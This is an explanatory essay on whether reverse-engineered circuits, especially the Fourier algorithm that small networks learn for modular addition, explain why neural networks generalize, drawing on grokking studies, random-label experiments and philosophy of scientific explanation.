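# Whether reverse-engineered circuits explain why neural networks generalize

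## What is being explained, and what counts as explaining it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, runs the network on examples and shifts the weights a little each time to reduce the error, so nobody writes the rule that turns inputs into answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the internals of trained networks to find out what rule they learned. Researchers have found the rule for a few small networks, most famously one that uses Fourier frequencies to add whole numbers modulo a prime.

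Researchers have also long wanted to know why neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. Finding the rule a network follows seems likely to help explain this, but how much it helps depends on what one wants explained and what one counts as an explanation.

### Fitting the data and getting new cases right

Researchers train a network on one part of their data, the training set, and hold back another part, the test set. For each input, the network computes a score, or logit, for every possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest score. Generalization means doing well on inputs that were not in the training set.

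The standard definitions, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give them, go like this. Take a classifier $h$, a training sample $S$, and the unknown distribution $D$ from which the examples come. The empirical error $L_S(h)$ is the fraction of $S$ that $h$ gets wrong. The true risk $L_D(h)$ is the probability that $h$ gets a fresh draw from $D$ wrong. The generalization gap is the distance between them:

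$$|L_D(h) - L_S(h)|$$

Nobody can compute the true risk, so in practice researchers estimate it using the error on the test set. A small gap does not make a network good, since a network that is wrong on 90% of both the training and test sets has no gap. The definition also doesn't cover performance on unusual or adversarial inputs, because it assumes that fresh inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

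Large modern networks generalize even though they are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Older statistical intuition suggests that they should fail on new cases, because a method flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the accidents of its sample. The classical guarantees, called uniform convergence bounds, ensure that training error is close to true error for every function a method might return, but only if that set of functions is limited enough.

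### Real labels and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and trucks. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives the runs without weight decay (a training penalty that pushes all weights towards zero) or random cropping of the images.

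| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true / random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

The Inception network, which had about 33 weights for every training image, fitted both the real labels and random ones perfectly. Only training on the real labels helped it classify new images better than guessing, which would score 10%. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of pure noise.

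Both runs used the same architecture, size and optimizer, so facts about those alone cannot explain why only one run generalized. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels rule out the objection that training in practice reaches only a few simple functions, even though the network can represent a great many. If training were that limited, it would have failed to fit the random labels, and the failure would have shown up as training error.

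Nor does explicit regularization, the family of techniques meant to keep a network simple, carry the weight. With weight decay and random cropping switched on, Inception's test accuracy rose from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is worth having, but most of the performance was there already. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient". (There was one exception on the sufficiency side: AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.)

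They also tried randomizing only some of the labels. Training error stayed at zero throughout, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Apparently a single network can learn the real pattern in its data and memorize the exceptions at the same time. Much of the work on circuits assumes this kind of coexistence.

### Circuits and grokking

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a computation we can identify and describe as an algorithm. A memorizing circuit gives the right outputs only on the training examples, while a generalizing circuit also gives them on other examples. It is very hard to tell which weights belong to which kind of circuit in a photograph classifier, so researchers have turned to much smaller problems where the correct rule is known in advance.

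The problems come from *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) on tables of arithmetic. The transformers had two layers and about 400,000 weights. Each entry in a table has the form $a \circ b = c$. Every number enters the network as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network trains on some of the entries and is tested on whether it can fill in the rest.

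In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. They gave the name grokking to a jump in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has become perfect.

The run just described used no weight decay. In other runs, weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, and it cut the amount of data needed by more than half compared with most alternatives. Any theory of grokking that relies on weight decay therefore has to explain both why it improves generalization so much on these tasks and how late generalization can happen without it.

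The delay was also typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize in the time allowed. With more data, the two accuracy curves ran closer together. For the table of permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. For a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized in the time allowed, even from 95% of the table. It memorized the training entries, as it might have with random labels, even though these labels followed a rule.

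Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical methods with no layers to reverse-engineer. A delay before generalization is therefore not, by itself, evidence of competition between circuits. Grokking is attractive to study because a network that already fits its training data goes from failing on unseen data to succeeding on it, in a single run and with the same training accuracy before and after.

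### Three questions about one sum

Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours. You add two numbers and subtract 97 if the total is 97 or more. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose a network is trained on half of these pairs and then correctly answers 13 for 60 + 50, which was not in the training half. Why does it get the right answer for a pair it wasn't trained on?

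Asking why a neural network generalizes might mean asking why the finished network answers unseen inputs correctly. This is the trained-network question. Answering it requires describing how the network's current weights turn the symbols 60 and 50 into a high score for 13, and showing that the same steps give the right result for the other 4,700 or so sums outside the training set. How the weights came about is irrelevant, so the answer would be the same if somebody had typed them in by hand.

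The training question is why training reached this network and not one that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Each of the roughly 4,700 missing entries could take any of 97 values, so the number of complete tables that agree with every training example has more than 9,300 digits, and only one of those tables is addition. A network could in principle produce any of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any labeling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, which for this problem comes to about 19,000 weights. A full account of the steps that lead to 13 does not explain why training did not end at one of the other tables.

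The general question is why networks trained in this way generalize across tasks and runs. The sum 60 + 50 is then one case among very many. Others include the same network started from different random weights, a network trained on another operation, and a network that sorts photographs of dogs and trucks. An answer has to identify something these cases share. It also has to allow for failures, since the same procedure produces a network that only memorizes when it is applied to random labels or to $x^3 + xy^2 + y$.

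The answers can bear on one another. Knowing which algorithm a network runs tells us what a theory of training has to account for, and if many runs ended in the same algorithm, that would be a clue to the general question. But getting from one answer to another takes a separate argument. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) distinguish explaining why a particular network makes the decisions it does from explaining why such networks generalize at all. They think it "far from obvious" that succeeding at the first would achieve the second. Their examples of the first include saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most influence a classification. The distinction applies to circuits too, but the doubt doesn't automatically, because circuits are meant to explain more than saliency maps do.

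Batterman and Woodward look for the general answer in the data. Natural images have a particular statistical structure, in which brightness changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, at every scale, and they argue that deep networks are well suited to exploiting it. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less sure that anyone has a complete answer. In their view, the popular idea that training prefers simple functions among the many that fit doesn't explain why the simple ones should be right. Wilson (2025), in *Position*, thinks the mystery is overstated and that long-standing statistical frameworks can characterize the behavior rigorously. None of these arguments rests on a reverse-engineered circuit. Batterman and Woodward do look inside real networks, but they study how the statistics of the layers' weights change during training, not the algorithm that any one network runs.

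### Explanation as knowing what would change the outcome

Two accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science fit this subject well. One is interventionism, which James Woodward set out in 2003. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), which he co-wrote, states its core claim that C causes E if and only if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E or the probabilities of E's values. An intervention is a manipulation of C that affects E, if at all, only through C. The standard example is a randomized experiment.

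An interventionist explanation identifies such a cause and shows how the outcome would have differed had the cause been different. Woodward calls these what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The entry's example is the electric field around a long straight wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and the charge along it, gives the field's strength, and it also gives the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's color is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Explanations also differ in what Woodward calls invariance, the range of changes under which they continue to hold. Hooke's law holds for a spring until someone stretches it too far, whereas Newton's law of gravitation holds under a far wider range of changes.

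By this standard, the random-label experiment already provides part of an explanation. When Zhang and colleagues randomized the labels and held the rest fixed, the Inception network's gap grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90, so the relation between images and labels is one cause of the small gap. Architecture also makes a difference when the labels contain something to learn. With true labels, replacing Inception with a plain network of similar size lowers test accuracy from 85.75% to 52.39%. Neither finding indicates which feature of the labels or of the architecture matters, or how much one could vary it before the effect vanished.

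Each question about the sum requires a different manipulation. For the trained-network question, one would remove or replace part of the finished network's computation (ablation) and check that its answers on unseen sums go wrong in the way the proposed algorithm predicts. The manipulation must affect those answers "only by way of C", so if cutting out a component also upsets computations elsewhere in the network, we learn little about that component's role from a drop in accuracy. For the training question, one would vary something about the training, such as the weight decay or the number of examples, and see whether a different network results. To answer the general question, one would need a factor whose manipulation shifts generalization over many tasks. Invariance is hardest to establish here, because a relationship found for sums modulo 97 may not hold for other tasks.

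### Explanation as showing how the parts do it

The other account comes from the new mechanists, philosophers who were thinking mainly of biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*). On this view, explaining how a nerve cell fires means describing the membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

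A causal claim alone falls short of this. A drug trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how it works, and the random-label experiment has the same limitation. Carl Craver sets a stricter standard, calling even the highly successful Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave the channels a role without specifying the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them.

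Mechanists also inherited a distinction that Wesley Salmon drew in 1984. An etiological explanation accounts for a state of affairs by the causal history that produced it. A constitutive explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts and their organization. For example, a constitutive explanation of why an engine runs would describe its pistons and camshaft, while an etiological one would describe the factory that built it. Most mechanists treat constitution as a non-causal relation because the parts make up the engine rather than cause it in the way the factory does.

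This distinction fits neural networks closely. A circuit that computes 60 + 50 = 13 constitutively explains the network's answer, so it addresses the trained-network question. The training question requires an etiological explanation, which the finished circuit alone does not provide. A mechanist could accept such an explanation, but only if it showed step by step how the training procedure built that circuit rather than another from random initial weights.

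The mechanists' preference for detail may become a handicap in answering the general question. Batterman and others have argued that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation. For instance, magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points although they have little in common at small scales, and physicists explain this by showing that the small-scale differences do not affect this behavior. If networks with very different internal structures turned out to generalize equally well, an explanation of that fact might have to leave out the circuits.

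The two accounts are partly compatible. Craver uses Woodward's interventions to decide which parts belong to a mechanism, and interpretability researchers do much the same when they ablate a component to test whether it matters.

### What interpretability researchers say they are explaining

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability include generalization in their definition of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty authors from companies, universities and research groups, reserves the term for work on "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". The review says that this work studies how a model solved a general class of problems, and distinguishes it from research that builds models simple enough to read from the start and research that investigates why a model made a particular decision.

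That is the trained-network question, asked about many inputs at once. Their procedure confirms this, since decomposing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses can all happen after training has ended. They count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets that person predict its behavior or achieve some other practical goal with it. They also list predicting when a model will acquire an ability among the field's goals, so training comes in more as an application of the method than as part of the definition.

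Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also write that what needs explaining about networks is how they generalize. They require an explanation to be model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that prompts it or gives it tools. It must also be falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous causal chain from input to output. Finally, it must be ontic, a term they take from Salmon, which means that it refers to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions.

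They add a stricter standard of accuracy than getting the outputs right. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts, layer by layer, match the network's own over a stated range of inputs. The choice of range matters because a lookup table and an addition algorithm produce identical outputs on the training sums. Even a perfect layer-by-layer match on those sums would leave open what the network does with a sum outside them, such as 60 + 50.

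In a well-known 2023 paper, Varma and colleagues proposed that training favors the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits for a given overall size of the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this as an example of a non-ontic explanation, which their definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes. An interventionist would care little about that classification and would want to know whether changing a circuit's efficiency changes which circuit remains after training.

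## What algorithm do networks learn for modular addition?

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then reverse-engineered it. They found that it places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and gives the highest logit to the number at the resulting angle. It does this on several circles at once.

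### The network

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network receives three symbols, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

An embedding matrix first turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. A single attention layer, with four units called heads, carries information about $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons follows. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Output weights then convert the neurons' activations into the 113 logits.

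Training lasted 40,000 epochs, with one update per epoch on the whole training set. The optimizer was AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

### Addition as rotation

Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a clock face. Adding $b$ to $a$ means starting at $a$ and turning the hand by $b$ steps. If the hand passes the top it simply carries on, so nothing extra is needed to subtract 113. The same trick works if each step covers $k$ places on the clock face instead of one. The number $k$ is the frequency, and the angle for a single step is

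$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

where $P$ is the modulus, here 113. A point on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and these are what the network computes with. For each frequency it uses, the embedding matrix turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention layer and the neurons then combine them according to the school identities for the sum of two angles. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, these are

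$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Since $\alpha+\beta$ is the same angle as $w_k(a+b)$, this gives the position of the sum on the circle. To score a possible answer $c$, the output weights compare that position with the position of $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

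The result is 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $P$ and smaller for every other $c$. The network then sums these results over its frequencies to get the logit for $c$.

The middle step is the hardest because it multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Scoring is easier because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for a given answer $c$, so the network can store them in its output weights.

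On a clock with 7 hours, 3 + 5 is 8, or 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at about 154°, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 is at about 257°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623 for the cosine of the sum and 0.782 for its sine, which are the coordinates of the number 1. The table shows the resulting score for each possible answer at this frequency and at the other two.

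| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 | −0.901 |
| $k = 3$ | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0.623 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone is enough to identify the right answer, which scores 1, while its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.623. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. These are the only distinct frequencies, because $k$ and $7-k$ give the same cosines. For the same reason, a clock with 113 hours has 56.

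### Why several frequencies help

On the larger clock, neighboring numbers are only about 3° apart. With the single frequency $k = 1$, the right answer has a logit of 1 and its neighbors have logits of 0.9985. The network would still get the right answer, but the ratio between two answers' probabilities depends on the difference between their logits. A difference of about 0.0015 makes the right answer only 1.0015 times as probable as either neighbor. Making it a thousand times as probable would require multiplying all the logits by nearly 4,500, which takes large weights that weight decay penalizes.

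Choosing a different single frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, stepping around the circle $k$ places at a time visits every position once, so some wrong answer always lands right next to the correct one. At frequency 14, the answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full turn.

Combining frequencies helps because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from frequency to frequency. The answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so it falls far below the right answer when the scores at frequencies 14 and 35 are added. An answer off by 16 still scores well at both, 0.994 and 0.961, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score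 above 2.6. With a single frequency at five times the strength, the right answer would lead by less than 0.01.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, 2023) found the same arrangement in a network with only 24 neurons that adds modulo 67. The network used frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26, and other training runs ended with different sets. They give the same reason, that using several frequencies lowers the loss without larger weights.

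### The evidence

How do we know that the transformer works this way? Nanda and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence.

They began by looking for periodic patterns. A Fourier transform splits any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and when they applied one to the embedding matrix, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength. Periodic patterns also appeared in the attention heads, the neurons and the logits. These patterns are suggestive, but a pattern in the weights need not affect the answer. One of the six frequencies in the embedding seemed to play no significant role later in the network, and the other five are the key frequencies.

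They then examined the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. If the algorithm is right, these weights should consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Those patterns reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55% of their overall size. For each pattern, the weights also define a weighted sum of the neuron activations, which should match $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. A single term of the predicted form explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each of the ten sums. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits over all pairs and all possible answers.

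The third kind of evidence concerns individual components. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. The neurons assigned to a given frequency also connected to the logits almost entirely through that frequency. Two of the four attention heads performed some of the multiplication, at frequencies 35 and 52. The weight such a head gives to $a$ or $b$ is a wave, and so is the information it carries, so its output contains products of waves. The neurons had to compute the products for the other three frequencies. The other two heads mainly amplified the embedding.

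The evidence so far shows that the network's parts look as the algorithm predicts. Ablation tests whether the network's performance depends on them. Performance is measured by the loss, which training reduces. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

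| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ at key frequencies in the neurons' activations | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten predicted patterns between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
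| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing the ten patterns left the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance, presumably because the rest acted as noise. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other single frequency did no harm. These results are hard to explain if the waves are a by-product of some other method.

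### How far the finding extends

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between runs. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. Among the networks they trained with weight decay, every one that generalized used some version of the algorithm.

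The fit was not always so close. In these further tests, the cosines explained 84% to 99% of the variance in the logits for 20 of the 21 networks, but only 64% for the other, which was trained on 80% of the pairs. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the cosines explained 71% to 89% of the variance, and the networks' embeddings did not concentrate on a few frequencies.

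Recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, can also learn this method. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, trained one on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, and it used six frequencies. Accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher when any one frequency was removed from the output weights. It fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four, and 0.885%, which is chance, with all six. The frequencies are therefore partly redundant for accuracy. This is compatible with the transformer result, because losing one frequency can shrink the margin between the right answer's score and the others, and so raise the loss, without changing which answer scores highest.

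In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 using a range of optimizers and some rules that change how the error signal reaches each neuron. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation. However, cosines of $a+b-c$ explained 90% of the variance in the logits under one rule and only about 40% to 70% under the others.

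That is far below the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for their main network. To check whether a second algorithm accounts for the rest, Sager and colleagues compared the unexplained part across networks with different random starting weights. The correlation was only 0.235, so there is little sign of anything that the networks share. They also fitted the cosines to their standard network's logits on training pairs alone, and the fitted function, used in place of the network, got every held-out pair right. The algorithm seems to explain the network's choice of answer much better than it explains the exact size of each logit.

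### How single neurons combine into the answer

Nanda and colleagues described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but they did not explain how ReLU neurons, which only add their inputs and replace negative sums with zero, compute the required products. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) criticized them for treating this layer as a black box, pointing out that checking its output on every input shows that the layer works but not how.

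Yip and colleagues studied transformers with fixed attention, which add modulo 59. Each neuron there responds mainly to one frequency, and its input and output weights are waves that are shifted by some angle, called the phase. They found that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. The neurons for one frequency have phases spread around the circle, so adding up their outputs resembles the way one estimates the area under a curve using thin rectangles, with one rectangle per neuron. The area has an exact formula, and it is proportional to the cosine that the algorithm needs:

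$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) complete the account for a simpler network, with one layer of neurons and no attention, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They mostly trained networks with 512 neurons on the full table for addition modulo 23, so those runs had no unseen pairs. Each neuron again settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase.

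Their explanation is easiest to follow if a neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with frequency $k$ and phase $\phi$ adds $\cos(w_k a+\phi)$ and $\cos(w_k b+\phi)$, squares the result, and multiplies it by $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$ to get its contribution to the logit for $c$. Up to a constant, this comes to

$$\cos^2\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_k c+2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c)+4\phi)\right]$$

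The first term in the square brackets is the useful one. It doesn't contain the phase, because the $2\phi$ in the output weight cancels the $2\phi$ in the wave produced by squaring. The other two terms are noise that depends on the phase and can make a single neuron favor a wrong answer.

With enough neurons, the noise cancels. Suppose five neurons share a frequency and have phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Doubling or quadrupling these angles gives the same five directions in a different order, and the cosines of five evenly spaced directions add up to zero, so both noise terms disappear. The useful term is the same for all five neurons, so it adds up. Four evenly spaced neurons would not be enough, because four times 90° is a full turn, and the noise term that depends on four times the phase would be identical in all of them. Pearce and colleagues give essentially this proof. They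 also trained a network with five neurons and a ready-made circular embedding, and it added modulo 67 without error.

In the trained networks of He and colleagues, the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly, a property they call phase symmetry. They compare this to a majority vote, in which individual biases cancel out. To measure how much the spread matters, they built 128-neuron networks directly from the formulas. The loss was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11 frequencies and phases covering the whole circle. It rose to 1.64 with only one frequency, and to 4.82 with all frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 23 answers.

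The factor in front of the square brackets remains. It does not depend on $c$, so at any one frequency it cannot change which answer scores highest, but it can make that frequency's contribution nearly vanish when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. Adding up all the frequencies also creates two false peaks, at $2a$ and $2b$. He and colleagues prove that the logit for $c$ is then proportional to

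$$-1 + \tfrac{P}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \tfrac{P}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \tfrac{P}{4}\,[c = 2b]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the equation holds modulo $P$ and 0 if it does not. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this gives 2.5 for the right answer 1, 0.75 for the false peaks at 6 and 3, and −1 for everything else. The right answer always wins.

The proof assumes squaring neurons, equal numbers of neurons at every frequency, and phases that balance exactly. Real ReLU networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, but He and colleagues have a good argument that the squaring assumption is harmless. ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the input term cancels when the phases balance, leaving only the absolute value. They tested this by swapping the activation function in a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. Accuracy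 fell to about 4%, which is chance, with the plain input or its cube, which change sign when the input does.

It is less clear how much of this applies to Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used 5 of its 56 frequencies and multiplied partly through attention. The formula they fitted to its logits lacks the factor that depends on $a-b$, and some researchers treat this difference as the sign of a separate algorithm. But phase cancellation within a frequency doesn't require all the frequencies to be present, so that part of the explanation could apply to the transformer too.

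### Following the circuit through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures to do this, each based on an ablation.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It is low if the Fourier circuit can solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can get the training pairs right without the Fourier circuit, as a network that has memorized them should be able to.

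The two measures divide the main run into three phases. During memorization, which lasted until about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The network was fitting the training pairs without using the key frequencies.

Circuit formation followed, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose, which means that the network's answers on the training pairs depended increasingly on the key frequencies. Restricted loss started to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrank.

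Test accuracy jumped during the cleanup phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly, restricted loss continued to fall, excluded loss leveled off, and the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this phase to weight decay, which removes the memorizing circuit because it needs larger weights.

So the generalizing circuit formed well before the network generalized. During the flat stretch, the remains of memorization were still interfering with the network's answers on test pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed these remains partway through training by keeping only the key frequencies, test accuracy was higher than that of the intact network. The network was therefore changing gradually inside, even though its test accuracy jumped suddenly.

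The same three phases appeared in the four runs with other random seeds. Memorization ended around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

### Measuring progress without hindsight

Both measures depend on the finished network, because the key frequencies vary from run to run and researchers can't tell which ones to keep or remove until training ends. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. They report that the curves look broadly similar. With this version, researchers don't need to know how a particular run ended, but they still need to know that networks solve the task with waves.

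*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measures the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the neurons' activations that depends only on the sum $a+b$. To calculate it, one averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum and measures how much of the variation remains. This measure does not refer to key frequencies either, but it requires knowing the correct rule and uses every pair in the table, including the test pairs.

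They trained 20 networks to add modulo 31, using updates of a fixed length so that the weights could keep moving when the loss was flat, and chose in advance which stretch of training to examine. Over that stretch, training accuracy was 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, yet the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a fresh set of output weights to the neurons' activations, using only the training pairs. With these weights, test accuracy reached 90% more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did, so here too the useful structure was in place before the network's answers reflected it.

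Restricted loss tracks progress toward grokking, but Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump in test accuracy would happen. The loss can fall for thousands of epochs beforehand, and the theory doesn't specify how low it must get. Later work has looked for warning signs instead. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a measure that separates runs that will grok from those that won't, 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy rises. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) has the stated aim of flagging the transition rather than explaining it. It proposes an alarm based on a different signal and reports the trade-off between early warnings and false ones.

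## Does the algorithm explain correct answers on unseen inputs?

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on about 3,830 pairs of numbers, and it also gives the right answer for virtually all of the other 8,900 or so. This success follows from the Fourier algorithm in a few lines. Suppose that the network's logit for answer $c$ is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and every weight $\alpha_k$ is positive. No cosine exceeds 1. If $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, every cosine is exactly 1, so the right answer gets the largest logit the formula allows. For any other $c$, the product $k(a+b-c)$ is not a multiple of 113, because 113 is prime and divides neither factor. Every cosine is then below 1, and the wrong answer loses. This holds for all 12,769 pairs, and nothing in the argument depends on which of them were in the training set.

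A real network follows the formula only approximately. With five equally weighted frequencies, the formula puts the correct answer's logit at least 2.4 above every other, so the network still answers correctly as long as every logit stays within 1.2 of the formula. The finding that cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits doesn't guarantee this, because it is an average over 1.4 million logits and could hide a few large errors. Ruling those out requires either proving a bound from the weights or running the network on every pair, which is quick for a table this small.

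Running the network on every pair shows that its answers are right, but the algorithm also explains why they are right and lets us predict what would happen if the network were different. For instance, if the network used only frequency 14, the closest rivals to the right answer would be those off by 8, so a slightly noisy version should tend to make that mistake.

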